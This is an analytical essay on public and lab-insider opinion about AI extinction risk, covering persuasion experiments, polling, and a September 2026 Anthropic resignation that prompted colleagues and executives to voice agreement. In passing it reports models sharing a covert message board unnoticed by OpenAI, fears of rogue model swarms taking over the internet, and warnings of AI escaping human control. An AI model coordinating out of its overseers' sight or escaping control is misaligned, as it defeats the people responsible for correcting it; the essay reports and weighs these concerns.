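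Meanwhile, the share of Americans who thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% (Quinnipiac University, 2026). Anyone testing a warning in 2025 or 2026 was therefore usually speaking to people who already disliked the direction of AI and would say, if polled, that it might kill everyone.

### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to hear Nate Soares of MIRI talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for 13 minutes, then took questions for about 35 minutes from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard and had collected counterarguments from colleagues. The audience then asked questions for 13 minutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the anonymous answers that 89 people gave before and after the event.

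They asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, assuming that nobody outside the companies did much to stop them. The average estimate rose by about 6 points over the hour, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Fifty-four of the 89 respondents gave the same answer both times, 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change. Respondents were picking from seven ranges, so a few people changing their answers were enough to move the median from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% one.

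People who knew least about the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it before, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. Among the 32 who had heard a great deal, 22% raised theirs. None of the 10 self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have given more weight to Kestin's counterarguments, such as the idea that language models learn human values from human writing, but two people are too few to tell.

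This audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. Before it began, 93% agreed with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk, compared with 70% of American voters in a July 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Their starting estimate of 50% was ten times the median among AI researchers in a 2023 survey, though the audience, unlike the researchers, was told to assume that nobody would restrain the companies. So the study provides little evidence of how the talk would affect people who would not have chosen to attend.

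The study also had no comparison group, and people answered the second questionnaire straight after the event, when they may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker. Forty people answered only the first questionnaire. If those who found Soares unconvincing were more likely to skip the second, the rise among people who answered both overstates his effect. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these limits, but Soares was also the speaker whose persuasiveness they were measuring.

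Confidence also rose, with the largest increase, 0.8 on a five-point scale, among newcomers. Kestin and Soares treat this as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs. It might equally be the effect on newcomers of hearing a fluent case from someone who has made it many times. A speaker who mainly wants people to be well informed should perhaps be uneasy if an hour's talk leaves beginners much surer about a question on which experts disagree widely.

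### Three minutes of reading

Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, gave each of 100 Americans one of four texts that took about three minutes to read, then asked how it had affected their concern about catastrophic risks and their support for federal regulation. One text adapted an analogy by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which humanity is like a child who inherits a company and has to hire an adult to run it, but can't tell which candidates are honest. Of the people who read that text, 52% said it had made them moderately or much more concerned.

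Each text had 25 readers, so the 52% is 13 people. Across all four texts, 79% of readers reported at least some increase in concern. A story about humans gradually losing control raised concern the most, and an explanation of why AI systems pursue goals too literally raised it the least, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

Wilson concluded that it is "highly tractable" to influence people's views of AI risk, but his design could not show that. He did not measure concern before the reading. He asked people afterward whether the text had made them more concerned, and polite readers of an alarming article will tend to say yes. He had no comparison group reading about something else. Twenty participants were friends and family, whom he thanks for letting him talk about AI risk for months. The study is fine as a trial run for a larger one, but campaigners should not quote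 the 52% as the effect of an article.

An earlier AI Impacts study, *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?*, used a stricter design. It surveyed about 570 Americans in four rounds. Participants estimated the probability that advanced AI would drive humanity extinct or largely disempower it, read one of eleven short arguments, and then estimated the probability again. One argument was a dummy that claimed AI might threaten humanity but explained only that it could contribute a lot to music production.

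In the main round of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it, and 65% didn't change it. On average, the real arguments raised the estimate by about 1.3 percentage points. Participants rated the music argument the third most compelling, but it was the third worst at raising their estimates. Wilson may therefore have partly measured people's willingness to call an argument good regardless of its content.

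In an early round that listed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates and only 7 raised them. This matters to campaigners because in ordinary life, people who hear the case for AI risk will sooner or later hear the case against it too. Those who were persuaded after hearing only one side may change their minds back just as easily.

AI Impacts called its poll "small and scrappy", and the results depended on details such as whether people typed a number or moved a slider. But the poll included a control argument, which the Harvard survey and Wilson's pilot lacked, and it found a far smaller effect than either of them. No published experiment from 2026 on extinction warnings seems to have both a control group and a later follow-up. This gap matters because the effects of political advertising often fade quickly, and a speaker who wants to build support for a law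 needs people to stay concerned until the vote.

### Do extinction warnings crowd out other harms?

Critics of public warnings worry that they distract listeners from the risks AI already poses. For this reason, a 2023 *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday. The editorial, which *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) quotes, ends with the claim that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

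Attention is limited, and AI already harms identifiable people. A committee that spends its autumn on superintelligence has less time for software that wrongly accuses benefit claimants of fraud. Those claimants tend to be poor and badly represented, so they lose the most when the subject changes. Critics also point out that this change suits the companies. A chief executive would presumably rather talk about a superintelligence that might exist in ten years than about a lawsuit over the product he sells now, and talk of superintelligence makes that product sound impressive.

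In reply, *Big Bang, Low Bar* asks why people should not care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. This is a good answer to someone who thinks extinction is not worth discussing, but a critic could agree and still say that in practice attention to one subject reduces attention to the other. That is an empirical claim, and experiments can test part of it.

In 2024, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions. One group's headlines were about AI as a catastrophic danger, another's were about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third's were about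 AI's benefits. The control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of *The New York Times* so that only the subject would differ. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years, and how serious each would be.

Headlines warning of extinction from AI modestly raised people's ratings of its capability to cause catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. People still thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe whichever headlines they had read, and the extinction headlines did not consistently reduce their concern about those harms.

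The word "consistently" is doing some work there, because the results for present harms were mixed.

| Rating of present harms after extinction headlines | Experiment | Change | Does it survive correction for the many hypotheses tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | First, 3,000 Americans | Up 0.18 | Yes |
| How serious they would be (1–10) | Second, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons | Down 0.42 | Just misses the usual threshold |
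| How likely they are (1–10) | Second | Up 0.36 | No |
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | Third, 4,800 Americans | Up 0.12 | No |
| How serious they would be (1–10) | Third | Up 0.11 | No |
| How likely they are (1–10) | Third | Up 0.07 | No |

The critics would predict the fall of 0.42, but the third experiment, which was larger, did not reproduce it. The other changes are mostly too small to trust, but they go in the opposite direction. The results suggest that a few headlines about extinction do not make an ordinary reader care noticeably less about biased software. Hoes told the University of Zurich that the discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" happening at the expense of present ones, which is a more careful claim than the paper's title.

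The experiments did not test the situation that most concerns the critics, in which someone has to divide limited space or money among harms. Participants rated each harm separately, so they could worry about all of them, whereas an editor has one front page and a research funder has a fixed budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, similarly treats the Zurich result as evidence against a simple distraction effect in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI have made documented social and environmental harms less visible.

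To test that, somebody would have to count things such as committee hearings, grants and newspaper space before and after 2023, and compare the counts with an estimate of what would have happened otherwise. Total attention to AI may have grown so much since ChatGPT that both subjects gained. The critics could also be right about regulators even though Hoes and Gilardi are right about readers, so campaigners overstate the Zurich study when they cite it as a refutation of the whole objection.

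### Messages about jobs, children and extinction

Extinction headlines may do little harm to other causes, but Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that they are not the best use of a campaigner's few minutes with a listener. In October 2025 they tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages each about jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each participant saw fifteen sets of four messages and picked from each set the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

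Messages about jobs ranked first, followed by those about children. Existential risk ranked last overall and last or second-to-last in most groups, though 18- to 24-year-olds placed it fourth of six. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially with the oldest respondents and people who had voted for Trump.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations. People avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage poorly with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers took them from work on other subjects and acknowledge that nobody has shown that they apply to warnings about AI.

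Forced choices show how messages compare with one another, not how much effect each has by itself. Even if every message made people more willing to act, one theme would still finish last. Three messages per theme is also a small sample. A single line about a chatbot therapist who "made me doubt what's even real anymore" sharply lowered the average for mental health, and three different sentences on extinction might have done better. Nobody in the test actually signed a petition. The researchers work for organizations that campaign or advise on such subjects, and they argue in their paper for a strategy that the result supports.

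In the researchers' focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs, the winning theme, but rarely connected them with politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A worker who fears that AI will replace her may take an evening course instead of writing to her representative.

Trippenbach and colleagues do want governments to deal with catastrophic risk. They hope that anger about chatbots and teenage suicide, for example, will lead to safety testing, outside audits and liability rules, which would then apply to more dangerous systems too. They concede that politicians might stop at age limits. Soares's objection to starting with milder issues also applies to this plan.

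The research firm Engagious tried to lead listeners from concern about AI's present harms to concern about catastrophic ones in one message. In July and August 2026 it ran focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the July script cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei as a reason to take catastrophe seriously. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

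In August, Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of the Hugging Face incident. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that future dangers that had sounded like fearmongering in July now seemed plausible to people of both persuasions. Participants mentioned *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and particular episodes of *Star Trek*.

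This isn't a clean test of the incident's effect, because the scripts differed between evenings. The August version also admitted that the danger sounded like Hollywood and replaced a line about AI making people dumber with one about AI being dehumanizing. Engagious gives no figures for the size of the change, had no control group and did not contact people again. But the result agrees with AI Impacts' finding that an argument from expert opinion did worse at raising people's estimates than any other argument, including the one about music.

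That might seem to be a problem for the Center for AI Safety's statement and for ControlAI, whose briefings begin with the names of experts. A commenter on the AI Impacts post offered a less worrying explanation. The argument told readers that experts put the chance of extinction at, for example, 5%, but many participants had started with a higher figure (the average was 24% and the median 11%). They may have lowered their estimates because they believed the experts. A list of eminent names with no number attached could have a different effect, especially on a politician whose main worry is looking foolish.

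The incident also gives people something to picture. Trippenbach and colleagues address a counterexample to their theory, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which influenced opinion about nuclear war although most viewers had never experienced one. They answer that viewers knew about Hiroshima and that many had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War. If they are right, warnings about AI may become more persuasive as incidents accumulate, whoever gives them.

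### Why so much agreement produces so little action

SmarterArticles compares the 53% of Americans who thought AI likely to destroy humanity with the 300 or so people who marched in London in February 2026, and asks what kind of belief this is. The comparison is slightly unfair because the poll was American and the march British, but an American march would not have been much larger.

One answer is that people can tell a pollster they are concerned about a danger without worrying about it much. In the same month that 46% of respondents told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending the human race, Rethink Priorities asked how much people worried in their daily lives about the negative effects of AI, and 72% said a little or not at all, while fewer than 10% said a lot. Someone who says she is "concerned" about an event may mean that she thinks it is likely, that it would be terrible, or that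 she often worries about it. The first two can be true even if she rarely thinks about it unless asked.

People also tend to expect AI's harms to fall on others. In an October 2025 study of 403 Americans, Travis M., in *Study Report*, found that 43% were more concerned about AI's effects on society than on their own lives, and only 2.4% were more concerned for themselves. Similarly, in a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey of 2,519 adults (2026), 48.6% called AI very or extremely risky for society, and 34.7% said the same of its risk to the average American. This makes sense for job losses or deepfakes, which hurt some people and spare others. But extinction would kill everyone, so people who answer this way are probably not thinking about extinction.

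People tend to see other problems as more pressing than AI. Rethink Priorities later asked people about the Center for AI Safety's statement and found that 59% agreed with it and 26% disagreed. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that the most common reason for disagreeing was that other things mattered more, ahead of rejecting the idea that AI would cause extinction, which 23.4% of those who disagreed did. In the five-country survey used in the research on jobs and children, people ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment.

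SmarterArticles adds that Gallup's March 2026 list of national worries, which healthcare topped, did not include AI among its 16 categories. Gallup chose the categories, so respondents could not have picked AI however much it worried them, and its absence reflects Gallup's expectations more than the public's.

In the October 2025 YouGov survey, 85% of people who had tried chatbots found them helpful. Unlike a smoker, who knows the cigarette itself is dangerous, someone using a chatbot to write a cover letter has no particular reason to connect it with the end of the world. She can believe the warning and keep using the product without feeling inconsistent, because her subscription contributes very little to keeping the labs going.

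Someone who fully believes a warning may still reasonably do nothing about it. If she joins a protest, she is very unlikely to change the outcome, and if the protest succeeds, she benefits even if she stayed home. Economists call this a free-rider problem, and it applies to any danger that everyone shares. The problem gets worse when people think the outcome is settled. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that nearly three-quarters of American adults wanted slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI. But very few thought that nobody would ever build AI at expert or superhuman level, and half expected companies to build expert-level AI with minimal safeguards.

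Most Americans worry about climate change but few have ever marched about it, so low turnout is poor evidence that people are lying to pollsters or have misunderstood the question. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact – and Want More Regulation* found that 65% of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. In the first round of Engagious' focus groups, participants supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Campaigners' main problem is a lack of urgency among the public. A politician can safely agree with her voters and do nothing, as long as few of them would change their vote over the issue.

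Very little research tests whether warnings make people care more, as measured by what they do. Hoes and Gilardi invited some participants to sign a petition for responsible AI development, but their article concentrates on the distraction hypothesis and does not report whether the extinction headlines led more people to sign. That result would be more useful to a campaigner than another poll showing that people are concerned. Most of these surveys were also done before September 2026, when an insider's resignation brought the subject to far more people than any experiment had.

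### What people think others believe

Sparkman and colleagues showed that Americans underestimate one another's support for climate policy. No published survey seems to have asked people how worried they think others are about AI causing extinction, so nobody knows whether the public, researchers or lab employees underestimate one another's concern about AI in the same way.

In an April 2023 poll, Rethink Priorities asked people to estimate what share of Americans thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause extinction within ten years. The median guess was 13% and the average 18%, while the actual share was 9%. People slightly overestimated how common the belief was, whereas pluralistic ignorance would have led them to underestimate it.

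Rethink Priorities asked people to guess how many others expect extinction as a way to check whether respondents were hiding their own views. Someone afraid of seeming unhinged might deny expecting extinction but still say that plenty of others expect it. The guesses were slightly higher than the direct answers, so a few people may have been holding back. But respondents may equally have misjudged how common the belief is in the country, and Rethink Priorities could not tell which. Tiede's work on climate opinion suggests a more mundane explanation, that people overestimate small shares of anything.

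The question was also about probability, and few people expected extinction within a decade. It leaves out people who think the chance is 5% and find that frightening, and there may be many more of them. If many Americans privately have this worry but think their neighbors don't, a campaign could make a difference by telling them how many people share it. If their guesses are already about right, they must have some other reason for keeping quiet, and publicizing the numbers will not make them speak.

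## A resignation in September 2026 and the colleagues who spoke after it

In September 2026, a junior researcher resigned from Anthropic and said publicly what he thought people in the labs believed. Within days, several of those people confirmed it under their own names, which partly answered the question of whether lab employees had been misjudging one another.

### The summer before

In late July, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, employees of the main AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counts more than 1,100 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and co-founders of Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, gives more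 than 1,300, so people were probably still signing. An employee reading the names could see who wanted a way to slow AI down but not who feared extinction, because people can also want that out of fear of hackers or unemployment.

In August people argued about when a slowdown would be wise. They also learned that OpenAI had spent months training models that had access to what amounted to a shared message board, and that the company noticed this only after the Hugging Face attack. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thezvi thought the details had made many people far more alarmed, and that they were right to be.

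On Sunday 6 September, Pachocki published an essay, *An Alien Mind*, in which he wrote that OpenAI's internal results led him to expect progress to continue into recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human help. He called for "extreme caution" and feared that nobody was ready for what would follow. Sloan (2026) quotes him in *Pacing consensus* as saying that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Pachocki hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the labs had agreed on safety standards. Sloan, who had marched in San Francisco in July, found it striking that even the industry's leaders were coming to agree on a slowdown.

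Two days before the resignation, one of the most senior scientists in the industry said publicly that his field was going too fast.

### What Coxon said

On the evening of Tuesday 8 September, San Francisco time, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had left Anthropic. It was already 9 September in London, so some accounts give that date. Coxon, a 27-year-old Briton, had worked for three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He had spent most of that time at OpenAI and the last four months at Anthropic.

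He wrote seven posts, and The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* reproduces or summarizes most of them. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He thought many OpenAI staff had not grasped what was at stake for civilization. He thought Anthropic staff had, but felt compelled to race because they believed a less careful company would otherwise get there first. He called this a "hubristic gamble" and thought people should not be settling such a question in a company's internal chat. This is close to the argument for a public right to know, because he objected to who was making the decision as well as to the decision itself.

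His most important claim was that those who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that this was not a marketing stunt. He added that many executives and senior researchers chose their words in the press "to sound sensible", but that he heard the same people express fear in private.

Coxon's complaint that the executives sounded calmer in public than in private is a fairly mild accusation of preference falsification. They had acknowledged the danger. Ghaffary, in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*, recalls that Dario Amodei had put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25% and that Elon Musk had estimated the chance of AI destroying humanity at up to 20%. But if Soares is right that listeners copy a speaker's attitude, a chief executive who calmly mentions a 25% chance of disaster teaches people not to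 worry about it.

Coxon had some hope that the companies could coordinate. He thought the Hugging Face attack had made it more feasible for American labs to agree to slow down. He also thought that preventing a global race might require governments or companies to make sacrifices, such as a temporary ban on improving what models can do. He ended by asking lab researchers whether they really wanted to start training a superintelligence without understanding its mind, and whether they would keep their heads down or "take this moment to call for different conditions".

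Coxon told the *Wall Street Journal* that people in the labs now talked of "crunch time" and "endgame", according to Crowdfund Insider's *Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resigns, Warning Labs Are Racing Toward Uncontrollable AI*. When *The New York Times* asked why he had left, he described "mostly a gradual emotional thing" that eventually snapped.

In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He worried about what it would do later, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners or skip steps in overseeing its models. He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people at the company justify pushing ahead. Readers who saw only the line "Neither company is acting responsibly" could easily have assumed he had witnessed misconduct.

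### The colleagues who answered

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that evening, about 80 minutes after Coxon's first post, according to the times encoded in X's post IDs. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He personally put the chance at ">10% within the next decade", meaning more than 10%, though some reports printed the figure wrongly. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one.

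Samuel Marks, who leads another of Anthropic's safety teams, posted a few hours later in a personal capacity. He wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". According to Nolan, Marks said that companies carry on because of commercial pressure and the fear of less responsible competitors. Marks thought researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Joe Benton, a third Anthropic safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

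People outside Anthropic's safety teams also spoke. Zeteo listed nine researchers and executives, including Coxon and Hubinger, who had spoken within 72 hours. Among the others, Anna Wang and Drake Thomas worked at Anthropic, Jason Wolfe and Marcus Williams at OpenAI, and Andreas Kirsch at Google DeepMind. Alex Turner had left Google DeepMind, and Geoffrey Irving had worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Thomas wrote that he and his colleagues would sacrifice all their equity to improve humanity's chances a little. Kirsch was worried that AI "will kill us all" and thought that saying so might get him into more trouble. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that companies needed to slow down.

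At least nine current employees of the three biggest frontier labs, including Marks, Benton and Steele, endorsed some part of the warning by name within about a week. Only one current employee had signed the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter by name.

*Inside the snowballing conversations at AI companies about a doomsday*, a *New York Times* article reprinted in The Straits Times, quotes messages the newspaper saw from an internal Anthropic chat. One employee wrote, "It's what we've all been saying," and added that it was now public. Another wrote, "Jacob took the group chat public", and thought this was a good thing. Staff at OpenAI, Meta and Google also discussed the posts in office channels, encrypted chats and private dinners. Six people told the newspaper that some workers were pressing their executives for a pause.

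Connor Leahy, by then the US director of ControlAI, said a "shroud of not speaking too publicly" had lasted a very long time because people feared seeming alarmist or extreme. "Now there's a bit of a dam break," he said. Leahy campaigns for restrictions on AI and had reason to hope this was true, but the internal messages support him. The remark that a colleague had made the group chat public suggests that people had already been saying the same thing in private.

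On 10 September Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff. It had begun as a side project to strengthen safeguards and help workers jointly "hold a company to its safety commitments". Mishkin spoke to people wondering whether to resign as Coxon had, but she also asked those who stayed to think about "how to use your leverage in staying". Using that leverage could matter more than any single resignation, since a company can replace one researcher far more easily than it can ignore several hundred who refuse a task together.

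### The executives agree

Anthropic responded on 9 September that it tested its models for dangerous abilities and that the world would benefit from a "lawful, verifiable way" for companies to pace the release of powerful models. The word "lawful" reflected a concern about antitrust law. Two people told *The New York Times* that companies feared breaking it if they agreed among themselves to slow down. On the same day, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's top policy executive, wrote that OpenAI would slow or stop work on systems it could not properly safeguard.

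On 12 September, Amodei published a 3,800-word essay arguing that companies had to increase their models' capabilities more slowly, and Altman and Musk soon agreed. Kommersant's *Politico* reports that Amodei feared a "swarm" of rogue models might take over the internet within 6 to 12 months and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He wrote of the resignation, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him" (quoted in paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*).

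paddo concluded that the two men had never disagreed about the facts, and that Amodei had gone on to publish a plan to keep building. This seems mostly right. Both thought AI might kill a great many people and that companies were moving too fast. They differed over what someone with those beliefs should do next, and Amodei's answer depended on other companies slowing down too. Nolan notes that on the very day Coxon resigned, OpenAI told reporters it had begun training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August.

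The essay also made it much safer for Anthropic's staff to speak, because an employee who endorsed Coxon after 12 September would have been agreeing with her chief executive rather than risking annoying him. Statements from the first four days are therefore better evidence of people's willingness to take a risk than later ones.

### How one voice can set off many

The sociologist Mark Granovetter set out the threshold model in 1978 to explain, among other things, why one crowd riots and a similar crowd does not. In the model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before she will.

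An employee's threshold is the number of colleagues she needs to hear speak before she will speak herself. If ten worried employees have thresholds of 0 through 9, one each, the employee with a threshold of 0 speaks first. The colleague with a threshold of 1 has then heard one person, so he speaks too. That makes two speakers, which is enough for the colleague with a threshold of 2, and so on until all ten have spoken.

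Now suppose the man with a threshold of 1 has just taken out a mortgage and wants two colleagues to speak before he risks it. The first woman speaks as before. He and another colleague both wait for a second person to speak, but nobody does, so nine of the ten stay silent. The average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6, and nobody has changed their mind about AI. But an outsider would conclude that the first group was very afraid and that the second had only one unusually worried member.

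The same reasoning works for large groups. F(s) is the share of people who would speak once a share s of the group had spoken. While F(s) is larger than s, more people are willing to speak than have spoken, so the number of speakers grows until F(s) equals s. In the first group of ten, once one person has spoken (s = 0.1), two are willing to speak (F = 0.2), so the chain continues. In the second group, only one is willing (F = 0.1), so the chain stops.

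In the example, the chain depends on the second speaker, and Hubinger may have played this part in September. Several researchers had left labs with similar warnings before, but Lichtenberg and Nolan both found this time different because people who still worked at Anthropic agreed in public. Hubinger replied little more than an hour after the post went up, before it could have drawn worldwide attention, so he presumably needed very little encouragement. The simple model counts every voice equally, but a reply from the head of alignment science probably influenced other people more than one from a new recruit would have.

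The model also explains why the response came as a surprise. Coxon later said he was "very surprised by everything". Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, thought neither Coxon nor the people amplifying him knew how far his posts would spread. A worried employee usually doesn't know her colleagues' thresholds, so she can't tell whether she is in the first group of ten or the second. This should encourage anyone who spoke up and got no response, since the silence may have had little to do with how many people agreed.

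### Other explanations

Fear caused by the Hugging Face attack was probably not enough by itself to make each employee speak independently of the others. OpenAI disclosed the attack in July, but employees' statements about extinction clustered in the days after 8 September. If the attack had been enough, they would more likely have spoken in July or August. Such incidents did play some part for Coxon, who told *Wired* that they had helped spur him to speak out, as Hall reports in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*.

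The attack and the chain could easily have worked together. In the second group of ten, one employee speaks and the rest wait. If alarming news made everybody slightly bolder, so that each needed to hear one fewer colleague, the two who were waiting for a second voice would need only one, and after they spoke the chain would run through all ten. The news would have had no visible effect until somebody spoke. A resignation in February could therefore fail to start a chain and a similar one in September could start one, although the listeners' thresholds were the same relative to one another.

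Earlier statements are a stronger rival explanation. More than 1,000 employees had already asked for a way to slow down, and Pachocki had followed them two days before Coxon. An OpenAI researcher who called for a slowdown on 9 September was agreeing with Pachocki, her chief scientist. Paul Christiano, whom OpenAI appointed to its nonprofit board that week, also warned of a "meaningful risk" that AI would escape human control in the very near term. Some who appeared to follow Coxon may therefore have been following Pachocki or the open letter. This would still fit a threshold model, but Coxon would come later in the sequence and perhaps matter less than the press supposed.

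Speaking had also become less risky. OpenAI had withdrawn its threat to take equity from departing critics, and researchers whom every rival wants to hire have less reason to fear losing a job, a fear that kept many insiders quiet. Coxon made a real sacrifice by leaving two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, since the company was about to go public, though he kept the equity he had earned at OpenAI. Kokotajlo had put nearly $2 million at risk in 2024 and reached far fewer people, so the size of the sacrifice does not explain the reach of the warning. Lower risk could explain why more colleagues replied. But speaking was still not safe for everyone in the fall of 2026, when OpenAI fired three safety researchers in a dispute over their contacts with an outsider.

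These explanations apply to insiders, but the general public's reaction needs a different one, because most people who saw the posts had not been hiding a fear of AI.

Lichtenberg compares Coxon's resignation with two earlier ones. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 got 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's warning that "the world is in peril", made when he left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, got about a million views in two days. Coxon got more than 100 million. Leike and Sharma were at least as well placed as Coxon to judge the danger, so Lichtenberg looks to the audience to explain the difference.

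He traces it largely to data centers. Hardly anyone was angry about them when Hinton left Google in 2023. Polls by several organizations show that majority opposition emerged in February and March 2026, as Sharma was leaving. By September, 64% of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos survey thought building data centers quickly was not good, and 77% worried about their electricity bills. The Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania had both moved to pause or restrict construction. People who already resent an industry will readily believe an insider who accuses it of recklessness.

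Lambert, a critic of extinction forecasts, makes a similar argument. In his metaphor, people had been striking matches on damp ground for years, and the Hugging Face attack and AI's mathematical breakthroughs dried it out during 2026. He adds that "fear sells" and that Coxon had some help. The *Wall Street Journal* had an exclusive story ready when Coxon posted, and Kokotajlo's appearance on Joe Rogan's podcast came out the same day. Lambert also suspects that Coxon had asked advocacy groups in advance to spread the word. He considers this normal practice, not a conspiracy.

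Coxon's wording probably also helped. Sharma warned of peril from AI and other risks, which is hard to picture, whereas Coxon wrote that AI "could kill us all" and gave a date.

Lichtenberg also offers a "less comfortable explanation", based on work by the economist Timur Kuran, who developed the idea of preference falsification, and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. In what they call an availability cascade, people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, whatever the evidence. In an information cascade, people sensibly copy others who seem to know more than they do, although most of those others may be copying too. Either can spread a true claim as easily as a false one.

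A threshold chain reveals beliefs that people already held. In an information cascade, people pick up a belief from one another and then mistake their agreement for independent confirmation. The staff at Anthropic look more like a threshold chain, because they had been telling one another the same thing for months. It's hard to say which describes most of the public. Polls in 2025 had already found that about half of Americans thought AI was somewhat likely to destroy humanity, so many people had a worry to reveal. But somebody who learned on 9 September that 100 million others were reading a post may have taken its popularity as evidence that it was true.

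### Counting the effect

The view count is the most quoted measure and one of the worst, because X counts a view each time the post appears on someone's screen, and one person can supply several. The claim in Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press story, that the posts reached more than 100 million people is therefore probably wrong. The count passed 100 million overnight, 115 million on 9 September and 150 million on the 10th. On the 13th paddo counted 169 million, about 28 times Leike's total, and Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate* gives over 170 million a little later, so most of the growth took two days.

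Sign-ups to campaign groups are stronger evidence, because they require people to act. According to the *Guardian* report that Formosa Deportiva republished, PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after the Hugging Face attack, then reached 681 in the week of Coxon's warning. But Amodei's essay, the replies from other insiders and PauseAI protests in Paris, London and Berlin came in the same week, so Coxon's warning can't explain all 681 sign-ups. Few of the new volunteers joined the march in San Francisco on 17 September, which drew about two dozen people. Emma, the bartender who filmed the interrupted Nvidia dinner, joined Pull the Plug after the Hugging Face attack had worried her and Coxon's resignation had worried her more. Her case is one example of how the two events could together lead someone to join.

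Politicians responded within two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican representative, wanted a special session of Congress, and Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, declared an emergency. Ro Khanna, a Democratic representative, wanted a new agency to regulate AI. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'* reports that Abdul El-Sayed, a Senate candidate in Michigan, used the resignation in his campaign. In 2023, Jean-Pierre had laughed at talk of everyone dying, so the range of views that politicians could safely express had widened.

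Some of this would have happened without Coxon. Lichtenberg counts a Labour MP's proposal to ban out-of-control models among the responses, but he presumably means the bill Sobel introduced in Parliament on 8 September, before Coxon posted anything. Sanders was already calling for AI safeguards. The House of Representatives soon began a seven-week recess, which made it easy for members to demand urgent action without having to vote on any. Trump rejected a ban, saying America should lead the AI race, and later wanted the companies to police themselves.

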